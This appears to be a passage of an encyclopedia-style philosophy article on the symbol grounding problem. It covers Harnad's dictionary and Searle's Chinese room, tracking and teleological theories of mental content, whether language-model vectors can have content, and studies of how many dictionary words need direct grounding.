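# Symbol grounding and whether amodal internal symbols can have representational content

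## What is the symbol grounding problem, and what is an amodal symbol?

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how a symbol inside a mind or a machine can be about something in the world in its own right, and not only because someone outside interprets it that way. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), during a dispute over whether thinking is a kind of computation. Computer systems that learn from written text have since renewed interest in the question.

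An amodal symbol is an internal symbol whose form is not specific to any of the senses. A mental image of a dog looks somewhat like a dog, but an amodal symbol for dogs resembles them no more than the word "dog" does. Much of twentieth-century cognitive science assumed that people think in such symbols. Critics such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubt that they serve any purpose in a mind that already has perceptual symbols. The symbol grounding problem concerns whether amodal symbols could be about anything in the first place.

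### Harnad's problem

Harnad defines a symbol system by eight features, which he draws from the theory of computation and from the psychologists and philosophers who modelled the mind on computation. The system consists of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a digital computer. The tokens are arbitrary in that their shapes have nothing to do with what anyone takes them to stand for. Explicit rules, themselves strings of tokens, determine how simple tokens combine and how one string is turned into another, and these rules depend only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system can be interpreted systematically, with its strings standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

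In written addition, for example, a clerk can get from "27 + 15" to "42" by recognising the marks and applying the rules to them, without thinking about quantities. A thermostat is not a symbol system. Its behaviour fits the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no statement of that rule and no parts that recombine into other rules.

The demand for a systematic interpretation is strict, because only a system with a good deal of structure can be interpreted coherently. Harnad (1992), in *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, points out that a reader of propositional logic can swap the interpretations of a system built from "and" and "not" with those of a system built from "or" and "not". If the reader swapped the interpretations of an arbitrary pair of symbols, the result would almost certainly not make sense. But where a swap does work, two interpretations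 fit the same symbols, and nothing in the symbols' shapes favours either.

Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up the characters for "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking those up leads to more characters, and so on through the dictionary.

Harnad tells the story in two versions. In the easier one, the learner already speaks another language. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered dead scripts and secret codes. Harnad thinks they do it by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world, helped by word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient people would have written down. In the other version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thinks this task is impossible, and he adds in a footnote that it would remain so even if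 the learner had all of Chinese literature and every Chinese computer program. The footnote matters more now than in 1990 because a language model starts from a very similar position.

For Harnad, the learner without a first language is in the situation of any mind that consists of a symbol system and nothing else. It passes from one meaningless token to the next and never gets off the "merry-go-round". Defenders of the symbolic theory had a stock reply, which he attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor among others: the symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world in the right way. Harnad does not exactly deny this. He complains that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition, and that his opponents treat it as a matter of plugging in some peripheral devices. (His own proposal ties the simplest symbols to sensory categories.)

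Harnad presents grounding as a problem only for theories of the mind. An engineer who only wants a program that gives good answers has no reason to insist that its symbols have meanings of their own. Harnad suspected that ungrounded programs would keep failing in cases their programmers had not foreseen. For example, a program that describes scenes might give wrong answers about whether a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Language models can now handle most questions of that sort, so this evidence is much weaker than it was, but the dictionary case does not depend on it.

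### The Chinese room

Harnad's other illustration, already famous by then, comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching shapes to shapes. The people outside call the papers they send in "stories" and "questions", and the papers he sends back "answers". With good enough rules, his answers match those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running the same program would do, Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

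Writers often confuse Searle's Chinese room with Harnad's dictionary. The retelling in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) even puts Harnad himself in a room with the dictionary. Harnad invited some of this confusion by presenting the two cases as examples of one problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are right to distinguish them in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Searle asks about understanding, which he doesn't explain, and he means his argument to cover every kind of program, including neural networks. Harnad asks how a symbol could have a meaning, whether or not the system around it understands anything, and his problem as he states it arises only for symbol systems.

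Searle and Harnad also disagree about how to solve the problem. Searle holds that even if some of the Chinese characters came from a robot's television camera, and some of the characters going out moved its arms, the man inside would only be getting more symbols he doesn't understand. In Searle's view, only something with the causal powers of a brain could have real understanding. Harnad objects that Searle never identifies the relevant powers, and that many of a brain's properties, such as its specific gravity, are surely irrelevant. He thinks the solution lies in the capacity to recognise and handle objects. He argues that a man with a rule book can carry out a program without understanding it, but can't do the work of a light sensor without being one, and that if he uses his own eyes as the sensor, he sees.

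Much of the long debate about the Chinese room concerns who or what is supposed to understand Chinese. The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only a part, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the whole system, work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. The dictionary case raises the question of what makes one squiggle stand for hamburgers and not for shoes. That question applies even to a symbol in a system that understands nothing, so it does not depend on who is right about the room.

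### Content, vehicle and "grounding"

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the physical or computational form that carries the content. The sentence "The station is north of the river" and a street map on which the station lies above the river have a content in common but carry it differently. The sentence is a string of words whose shapes are unrelated to stations or rivers. On the map, distances between marks correspond to distances in the town, so a mapmaker cannot put the station north of the river without also showing roughly how far north it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point with Paris, which both a name and a map can refer to.

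The sentence and the map would mean nothing without people to read them, so their content is borrowed from their readers. Intentionality is the technical word for being about something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. Searle thinks the apparent intentionality of computers likewise lies in the minds of the people who program and use them. The reader's own thought about the station presumably needs no further reader, since otherwise each reader's thought would need another reader, without end. Content that is not borrowed is called intrinsic content.

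Content is "intrinsic" in this sense if it does not depend on an observer's interpretation. It can still depend on things outside the head. A thought about stations might owe its content entirely to a history of dealings with stations and still have that content intrinsically. Harnad sometimes asks for more. He writes that the symbols in a book mean nothing *to the book*, because there is nobody home in a book. This brings back Searle's worry about understanding, and probably consciousness too. The grounding problem needs only the weaker notion, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also use.

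Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding". Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, such as a concept of dogs to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects that concept to other representations in the same head, such as a visual memory of a dog. Relational grounding connects the word "dog" to other words, such as "pet" and "furry", as a definition does. Communicative grounding occurs when two speakers check that they mean the same thing by "dog". Engineers also call a program grounded when it draws its answers from a store of facts, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding.

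Only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. A dictionary supplies plenty of relational grounding, but that did not help the learner. Sensory links are also insufficient, because they connect a symbol to an image, and the image must itself be connected to the world. Harnad concedes that an inner copy of the shapes a horse casts on the retina no more means a horse than the image in a camera does.

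### Perceptual and amodal representations

Perceptual and amodal representations differ in their vehicles. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Barsalou (1999) defends a perceptual theory on which seeing a chair puts the visual system into a certain state. Attention selects part of that state, memory stores it, and the stored part later serves as a symbol for chairs. Barsalou calls such a symbol modal because it resides in the same system as the perception that produced it. For example, the neural systems that represent colour during seeing also represent the colours of absent things, at least to a significant extent. Such a symbol is also analogical, meaning that its structure corresponds somewhat to that of the original perceptual state.

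Amodal theories add a step that Barsalou calls transduction, which converts the perceptual state into an item in a different code, held in a different neural system. He defines a symbol as amodal when its internal structure does not correspond to the perceptual state that produced it. The symbol's link to that state is therefore arbitrary, like the link between the word "chair" and chairs. For example, blue looks more like green than like red. Perceptual symbols for the three colours should preserve that ordering, but amodal symbols need not, just as the word "blue" need not be more similar to "green" than to "red".

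Representations in neural networks can be amodal. In the simple networks that Barsalou discusses, a layer of input units codes the perceived features of an object, and a hidden layer serves as a rudimentary conceptual system. The connections between the two layers start at small random values. Different starting values lead to different hidden patterns for the same perceived chair, so Barsalou calls the relation between the hidden pattern and the perceived object arbitrary. He exempts networks that use the same units for perceiving and for thinking. Whether perceptual and amodal symbols can be sharply distinguished is disputed.

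The standard amodal theory is the language of thought hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, it had a following in the late Middle Ages, then was neglected until Fodor revived it in a 1975 book. Fodor claimed that people think in sentences of an inner code, which philosophers call Mentalese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, this code has a combinatorial syntax and a compositional semantics. Its symbols combine by rule into larger expressions, and the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together.

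Fodor argued that there was good reason to think Mentalese was real because the best theories of psychological activity posited it. He also extended to thought an argument that Noam Chomsky had made about language, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts, and someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Thoughts with reusable parts would explain both facts.

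This argument concerns the structure of thoughts and leaves open what kind of symbols they are made of. Barsalou lists Fodor's book among the general statements of the amodal approach, but he argues that perceptual symbols can also combine by rule and form propositions. If he is right, the fact that thoughts can be recombined does not favor amodal symbols over perceptual ones.

### What form thoughts take, and what makes them about something

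The form of thought and what makes it about something are separate issues, though people often treat them as one, and Barsalou comes close to doing so. He counts the grounding problem among the failings of amodal systems, arguing that their defenders never explained how amodal symbols connect to perceptual states and to things in the world. This is a fair complaint about those theories, but it does not show that the problem arises because the symbols are amodal. The word "chair" is as arbitrary as any symbol in Mentalese, and although its content is borrowed, its arbitrary shape does not prevent it from referring to chairs.

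Resemblance alone does not determine what an image represents. A stored image of a dog resembles many dogs and some wolves, and it resembles other pictures of dogs more closely than it resembles any animal. Something else must make it an image of dogs, perhaps the animals that caused it or the way its owner uses it. The view that all thought is perceptual therefore does not by itself explain reference, and a believer in amodal symbols might have a decent explanation. To show that amodal symbols lack content, a critic would have to show that whatever gives perceptual representations their content is unavailable to amodal ones.

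### Language models

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer then computes new vectors from the previous ones, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The network uses the result to compute a probability for every token that might follow. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

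The model learns this by training on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about France. The network's internal states are the vectors it computes between input and prediction, and any claim that a language model represents the world is primarily a claim about these states.

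Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up close together in the vector space, so a vector's position reflects how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore deny that these vectors are arbitrary in the way that the symbols of a classical program typically are. Harnad had exempted neural networks from the grounding problem so long as they remained nonsymbolic, but warned that a network that acquired the systematic structure of language would face it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models face the problem in any case, and they call the new version the vector grounding problem. The vectors come from statistical relations among tokens, so using numbers instead of symbols does not seem to connect a model any better to the world. It is slightly awkward to ask whether the vectors are amodal, because Barsalou defines the term by comparison with perceptual states, and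 a model that takes in only text has no sight or hearing for its vectors to resemble.

GPT-3, from 2020, was a text-only model, trained on writing without images, sound or action. Developers now train most leading models on images as well as text, so that a picture and its caption receive related vectors, and give them tools to run searches or execute code and receive the results. The text-only model remains the hard case for philosophers because it closely resembles Harnad's learner, who has a library but no first language. A camera or a search tool gives a system further causal links to the world, so evidence from a model that has them cannot show what text alone provides.

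## Can a symbol be about something because it tracks it?

Harnad's learner has many symbols but no contact with the things they stand for. Many philosophers think a symbol gets its content from causal contact with those things. On a tracking account, a symbol is about whatever it reliably indicates, or whatever it has the function of indicating. For example, a state in someone's head is about dogs because dogs cause it.

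Modern causal theories of content go back to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Stampe considers a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because Judy played the right part in producing it. In 1981 Fred Dretske restated the idea in terms of information, and Fodor later developed his own version. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe the resulting view, informational semantics, as the claim that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between the world and words or brain states.

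The tracking account leaves out definitions. Stainton and Viger (2000) quote Fodor's principle that having one concept never requires having any other. In principle, a person could have a symbol for dogs without having one for cats or animals. If Fodor is right, Harnad's learner was wrong to look for meaning in definitions, because a symbol can have a meaning without one.

Some signs track things without any mind being involved. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, and smoke means fire. These signs can't be false, because smoke means fire in this sense only if there was a fire. But a thought can be false, as when someone thinks a child has measles and she is well. A tracking account starts from signs that can't be false, so it has to explain how thoughts can be.

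### The disjunction problem

On the simplest tracking account, a symbol S is about a property P if P reliably causes S. Suppose someone has an internal symbol, written DOG to distinguish it from the English word. It becomes active for 95 in every 100 dogs she sees, and for 10 in every 100 foxes she sees at dusk. If she sees 100 of each, DOG becomes active 105 times, and dogs cause 95 of those activations, or about 90 per cent. We would naturally say that in the other ten cases she mistook a fox for a dog.

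The simple account rules this description out. The ten firings are mistakes only if DOG means *dog*. But dogs and foxes at dusk together cause all 105 firings, so DOG is a better sign of "dog or fox at dusk" than it is of dogs. If a symbol means whatever it most reliably indicates, then DOG means *dog or fox at dusk*, and she was right about every fox. Any other animal that set off the symbol would also become part of its meaning. Fodor made this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, famous in 1984, although Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* traces the essence of it to a paper Dretske published in 1983.

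A defender might answer that 10 in 100 is hardly reliable. Roche and Sober consider accounts that set a high threshold, and they see no reason to put it at 0.95 rather than 0.949. Any threshold can also be met by describing the foxes more narrowly. The ten foxes presumably had something in common, such as standing half hidden in long grass. Foxes in that position might set off DOG nearly every time, and the symbol would then mean "dog or fox half hidden in long grass".

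The problem is serious because many philosophers think that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. A solution has to separate the causes that determine a symbol's content from those that don't, without assuming that anything already has content, since the aim is to explain where content comes from.

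### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's first solution was to let only the learning period determine a symbol's content. A teacher shows the pupil dogs in good light, along with foxes and stuffed dogs, until DOG fires for real dogs and nothing else. During this period, the probability that a dog is present, given that DOG fires, is one. The content stays the same after training ends, so if DOG later fires for 10 of 100 foxes at dusk, all ten firings are mistakes.

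Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time before they settle on the correct use, if they ever do. His more serious objection is that if a fox had turned up at dusk on the last day of training, DOG might well have fired, because nothing in the pupil's eyes or brain changes when she graduates. She had therefore learned to respond to dogs and some foxes at dusk, and her lessons included no such foxes only by accident. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her about dogs and not foxes would explain the pupil's content by the teacher's, which would itself need explaining.

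Stampe's own idea, that only causes operating in normal conditions count, has a similar problem. Even if only dogs set off DOG in good light, DOG could still mean *dog in good light*, and nothing so far explains why the symbol should keep the same meaning in poor light.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, is based on which causes depend on others, regardless of how often each one operates. Foxes set off DOG only because she mistakes them for dogs and dogs set off DOG. If dogs didn't set it off, foxes wouldn't either. But dogs could still set it off if foxes didn't. For example, a good pair of glasses might reduce the rate for foxes from 10 in 100 to zero without changing the rate for dogs. Fodor calls this relation asymmetric dependence.

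The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theory three conditions. The symbol DOG means *dog* if it is a law that dogs cause DOG, if anything else that causes DOG does so only because dogs do, and if this dependence holds at a single time, not just historically. The last condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food once did, since salivation is not a thought about food.

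On this theory, what DOG means doesn't depend on how often each animal causes it. If someone met 20 dogs and 1,000 foxes at dusk, dogs would cause about 19 firings and foxes about 100, but DOG would still mean *dog*. Nor would it mean *dog or fox*, because "dogs or foxes" would stop causing DOG if dogs did, whereas dogs could go on causing it after foxes had stopped. The theory also covers thoughts that don't come from seeing an animal. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, but it sets off DOG only because dogs do.

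Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a microelectrode in the right place could set off the symbol DOG whether or not dogs could. DOG therefore fails Fodor's test, and almost any brain state would fail in the same way. The test has another problem with things that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both of them jade. Anything that stopped one mineral from setting off their symbol for jade would have stopped the other, so neither cause was more basic, and the symbol could mean neither mineral. It could not mean *jade* either, because its links to jade, jadeite and nephrite would all have broken together.

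Critics also ask why uses of DOG caused by foxes should depend asymmetrically on uses caused by dogs. The obvious answer, that the thinker mistakes the fox for a dog, assumes that DOG already means *dog*. Fodor needs an explanation that does not rely on meaning, and it is hard to see what it would be. Asymmetric dependence describes well how mistakes relate to correct uses, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes them mistakes.

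### Functions

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to air pressure as well as to temperature. It is a thermometer rather than a pressure gauge because people use it to measure temperature. Biological functions don't depend on a user. On the usual view, a body part's function is whatever past parts of that type did that led natural selection to preserve them. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is damaged and secretes none. Function-based theories of content, also called teleological theories or teleosemantics, likewise treat error as a failure to perform a function.

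Dretske adopted such a theory in 1986 and developed it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). On this theory, a representation is a state whose function is to indicate something. If the function of DOG is to indicate dogs, then all ten firings for foxes are failures, and a thousand such firings would be failures too.

Dretske still has to explain how DOG got that function. Natural selection might have given rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. It is much less likely to have shaped individual human concepts, because people would then have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. Dretske therefore lets learning supply functions too. This raises the problem of Fodor's fox on the last day of training again, because we can ask whether learning gave DOG the function of indicating only dogs or dogs and the occasional fox.

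On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a representation means depends largely on the systems that use it. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger at that place and time. It would mean this even if beavers often splashed for no reason, because the signal needs only to have been right often enough for diving to help on the whole. On this approach, DOG means *dog* if the presence of dogs explains why acting on DOG has worked in the past.

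Karen Neander explains a representation's content by the systems that produce it. On her theory, a visual state represents red if natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to red things by going into that state. The theory covers only sensory representations, not concepts such as DOG.

All these theories make content depend on history, and some philosophers find the consequences absurd. Donald Davidson imagined that a freak collision of particles produces an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks just as Davidson would and fools his friends. But he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on these theories his brain states have no functions and his thoughts are about nothing. Millikan and Neander accept this result and compare it to a discovery in chemistry. In 1700, water that was not H2O seemed possible, even though it was impossible.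 Others, such as Bence Nanay, keep the link between content and function but define functions without reference to the past.

### What does the frog see?

A frog feeds itself by shooting out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In 1990 Fodor asked what the state in the frog's brain represents. Suppose, unrealistically, that all the flies in the frog's pond, and nothing else there, are small, dark and moving. If snapping at flies helped frogs to survive, then so did snapping at small, dark, moving things, and a biologist could describe the function either way. The choice determines whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, so if both descriptions are equally good, the appeal to functions has not solved the problem of error.

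Millikan holds that the state means *frog food*. The frog's prey-catching system exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them only when the state coincided with food. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore wrong. Neander thinks the state means something like *small, dark, moving thing*, because a frog's eye can't detect nutritional value and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. On her view the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander argues that her answer also fits the science of vision better, since perceptual psychologists assume that the visual system represents an object's surface features before anything deeper.

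Paul Pietroski proposed a counterexample to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Yet a kimu might fail to recognise a snorf in front of it, and would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among the snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence and asks how else an animal could represent food as food, since it can't see that something is nutritious. That is a reasonable question, but *red* still seems the better description of what the kimu see.

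Other philosophers have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar suggests *small, dark, moving frog food*, and Manolo Martínez suggests something close to *fly*. Daniel Dennett thinks that nothing settles the matter and that this does no harm. Frances Egan was more pessimistic. In a comment on the philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that no version of the informational or function-based theories is enough to pick out contents as precise as the ones philosophers usually ascribe to mental representations.

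Egan's complaint is hard to answer, but it does less damage here than it might elsewhere, because every candidate for the frog's content is something in front of the frog. Even if no fact decides whether the symbol means *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*, it is not empty in the way that the characters in Harnad's dictionary are. The dispute is about how precisely tracking can determine a symbol's content.

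### The distality problem

When someone sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on her retina, and the pattern leads to the firing of DOG. The firing is a sign of every link in this chain. The distality problem is to explain why DOG is about the dog rather than a nearer link. When someone reads about a dog, the nearer links include the word on the page.

Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets point the bacteria down towards the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but one could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The bacteria can detect the mud only by detecting the field.

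Asymmetric dependence appears to assign DOG the wrong meaning. Suppose dogs set off DOG through a single pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped setting off DOG, dogs would stop too. If dogs changed their appearance, they would no longer set off DOG, but the pattern still would. The link from dogs therefore depends on the link from the pattern and not the other way round, so DOG should mean the pattern. In reality, dogs produce many patterns and sounds, none of which is basic, so no single link seems to be left to determine the meaning.

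Probabilities do not solve the problem either. The disjunction problem arose from asking how likely it is that a dog is present, given that DOG fires. One could instead ask how likely DOG is to fire, given a dog. The answer is 95 per cent for dogs, 10 per cent for foxes at dusk, and 52.5 per cent for the two groups together, so by this measure DOG represents dogs. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed a theory of this kind in 1999 for symbols that stand for natural kinds, such as animal species. But suppose that DOG fires whenever a certain pattern falls on the retina. The probability is then 100 per cent for the pattern, so by the same measure DOG would represent the pattern rather than dogs.

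Going back to asking what is most likely given that DOG fires can help with the distality problem. If dogs produce many different patterns, a dog may be more likely than any one pattern. But "dog or fox at dusk" is more likely still, so the disjunction problem remains. Roche and Sober show that this trade-off is general. They examine eight simple theories that use only causes and probabilities, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some of these solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

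Rupert's restriction to natural kinds may rule out retinal patterns as what a symbol means, since these are not natural kinds, but it doesn't obviously rule out words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who has often heard "What animal goes oink, oink?" and has seldom seen a pig. The question might be better at setting off her PIG symbol than pigs are, in which case PIG would mean the question.

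Function-based theories at least give a reason to say that a state represents a distant object, such as prey, rather than the light or retinal image through which the animal detects it. Bare correlations apparently can't. Millikan can say that a frog's state represents prey because prey feeds the frog, while light and retinal images do not. Neander argues that selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to prey, and not the reverse. Critics doubt that this fits with the rest of her theory, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. Dretske held that if an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect a thing, such as recognising a dog by its look or its bark, then its state has no fixed list of nearer causes to represent. It is disputed whether this works, and it seems to imply that an innate sense could never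 be mistaken.

### Why the symbol's form does not matter

None of the repairs requires a symbol to resemble what it is about. A column of mercury does not look hot, and a splash does not look like danger. Fodor's DOG, which Cain describes as an amodal symbol in *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts*, can satisfy asymmetric dependence as well as an image can. The form of DOG affects which inferences it enters into, as Gifford explains in *Structuring Thought* (2016), but its content depends on its relation to dogs. Images need such a relation too, as Stampe's example of the twins shows. Prinz himself uses one in his condition, quoted by Artiga (2012), that things of a given kind must cause the concept in nearby possible worlds.

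Two of the function-based theories do place requirements on structure. Millikan requires the differences among a set of signals to correspond to differences in the world, as the length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. But sentences with arbitrary names also meet this requirement, because replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" changes whom the sentence is about. Neander adds the requirement that relations among representations be similar to relations among the things they represent. This might exclude a set of purely arbitrary tokens, but she imposes it only on sensory representations.

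An arbitrary symbol needs something to connect it to the world, which Eric Margolis called a sustaining mechanism in a 1998 paper. A vet might recognise dogs by their anatomy, a child by their shape and a blind person by their bark. Someone who has never seen an aardvark might rely on a zookeeper to point one out. People with different mechanisms may believe quite different things about an animal, but their symbols have the same content as long as each mechanism keeps the symbol locked to the same property.

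Rupert, in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, explains how this is possible. A cause can work through intermediate steps that need not be part of the symbol's meaning. Fodor allowed even a person's other beliefs to serve as steps, provided that one can describe the resulting link without mentioning what those beliefs are about. Rupert adds that the steps might include sensory routines and images of the kind Harnad emphasised. Harnad's sensory categories would then be one way of connecting a symbol to the world, and there could be others. But a symbol with no mechanism connecting it to the world would track nothing and would have no content of this kind.

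Rupert also argues that Harnad was wrong to aim the grounding problem at computational theories in particular. A programmer can decide that a symbol in a chess program stands for the queen, but nobody was there to assign meanings when the first minds appeared. Any materialist theory of the mind faces this difficulty, because a pattern of firing neurons is a physical state too, and something has to make it about the queen. If tracking is the answer, Rupert thinks it applies straightforwardly to computational symbols.

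Tracking can't explain the content of every symbol. Negation and addition don't affect anyone's brain, and thoughts about tomorrow aren't caused by tomorrow. Defenders usually reply that tracking is sufficient for content but not necessary. A symbol for unicorns might get its content from symbols for horses and horns, which do track things, and the meaning of "not" might lie in its relations to other symbols.

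## Can a symbol get its content by labelling something that already has content?

Labelling accounts extend the idea that a symbol for unicorns might get its content from symbols for horses and horns. On such an account, a symbol gets its content through its attachment to something that already has content, such as a perceptual category, a store of information or a word. (Prinz also calls some symbols labels, but he means items that a property reliably sets off, which is closer to tracking.)

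### Harnad's hybrid system

Harnad's solution to the grounding problem joins a symbol system to two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. He starts from two human abilities, using horses as his example. People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, which he calls discrimination. They can also call a horse a horse and not a donkey, which he calls identification.

Harnad thinks a mind needs only analogue copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses to discriminate between them. The degree of overlap between two copies gives the degree of likeness. Copies don't work for identification, because a horse casts a different pattern from every angle, and the patterns of horses shade into those of donkeys and mules. A learning mechanism therefore has to filter the copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from anything the learner might confuse with them. The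 learner acquires what is in effect a horse detector by trial and error, with some penalty for sorting things wrongly, and then attaches the arbitrary name "horse" to it.

Names can then be combined to define new ones. In Harnad's account, a robot with detectors for horses and for stripes could store the string "zebra = horse & stripes" and recognise the first zebra it came across. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two names, even before any zebra has affected the robot. The robot would also need words such as "and" and "all", which Harnad thinks are probably innate.

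In 1991, Harnad and two colleagues tested a small part of this scheme on neural networks. The networks first learned only to reproduce eight lines of increasing length. The researchers then trained them to class the four shortest lines as "short" and the others as "long". Learning the labels changed the networks' internal representations, so that the patterns for lines in the same class were almost always closer together than before, and those for lines in different classes were further apart. Harnad thinks the representations also constrain how the labels combine, because in his hybrid system a string of symbols must fit what its parts stand for, whereas in a pure symbol system it only has to follow the grammar.

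One objection to the scheme is that a horse with painted stripes fits the description "horse & stripes" but is not a zebra. Harnad replies that categories are provisional, and that a learner who starts meeting painted horses will find better features to go by. This is a sensible account of learning. But if the learner is correcting a mistake, "zebra" must have excluded painted horses before she could tell them from zebras, so her description did not settle what the word was about. It may be better to regard "horse & stripes" as a sustaining mechanism in Margolis's sense, which helps connect the symbol to zebras without giving its meaning.

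The horse detector has a similar problem, since a mule in poor light might set it off. Harnad replies that people are answerable only to the consequences of sorting things wrongly, to the extent that those consequences matter to them. His view is therefore close to the function-based theories, and it has the same difficulty specifying exactly which category the consequences determine.

### How many words need direct grounding?

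In 1992 Harnad did not know how many names a learner would have to ground directly before definitions could supply the rest, and he later worked on the question with a group in Montreal. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. They then look for a grounding set, a set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

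Suppose a tiny dictionary explains "big" as "large", "large" as "big", "human" as "person", "person" as "human", and "giant" as "large person". A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the dictionary. If she knows "big" and "person", she can look up "large" and "human", and then "giant". Two words are enough because the dictionary contains two circles, and she needs to know one word in each. Knowing "large" and "human" would also be enough.

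To find such sets in real dictionaries, the researchers first removed every word that no definition uses, like "giant" in the example, and repeated this until no more words could be removed. They then searched the remaining words, which they call the Kernel, for the smallest grounding set. No known method can do this quickly for every network, and for the two larger dictionaries they found only sets that were nearly the smallest, after several days of computing.

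| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5 per cent of the words or fewer could define all the others. The analysis simplifies a good deal. It uses only the first meaning of each word and treats a definition as an unordered collection of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it does not distinguish "dog that bites a man" from "man that bites a dog". Someone who knew only those 373 words would probably not learn English from the Cambridge dictionary, and the researchers claim only that definitions could suffice in principle.

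The figures also don't show which words people actually ground through their senses. Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets, and the network gives no basis for choosing among them. Between 51 and 84 per cent of the words in the sets the researchers found come from the Core, a central part of the Kernel whose words are defined only by one another. Children learn Core words early, and adults use them often, but on average these words are about as abstract as those outside the Kernel. The Core words in the smallest sets were more abstract than other Core words, whereas one would expect them to be less abstract if the smallest sets were lists of sensory labels. Harnad can reply that he needs only some grounding set that people can learn through the senses, and that this set might be much bigger than the smallest ones.

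Harnad (2025) argues in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that the words in a definition must be grounded for the learner but need not be for the source. A reader can learn what a zebra is from a printed dictionary, even though the dictionary understands nothing. Harnad thinks a reader can also learn this from a language model, although he denies that the model has any grounded words.

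### Mental files

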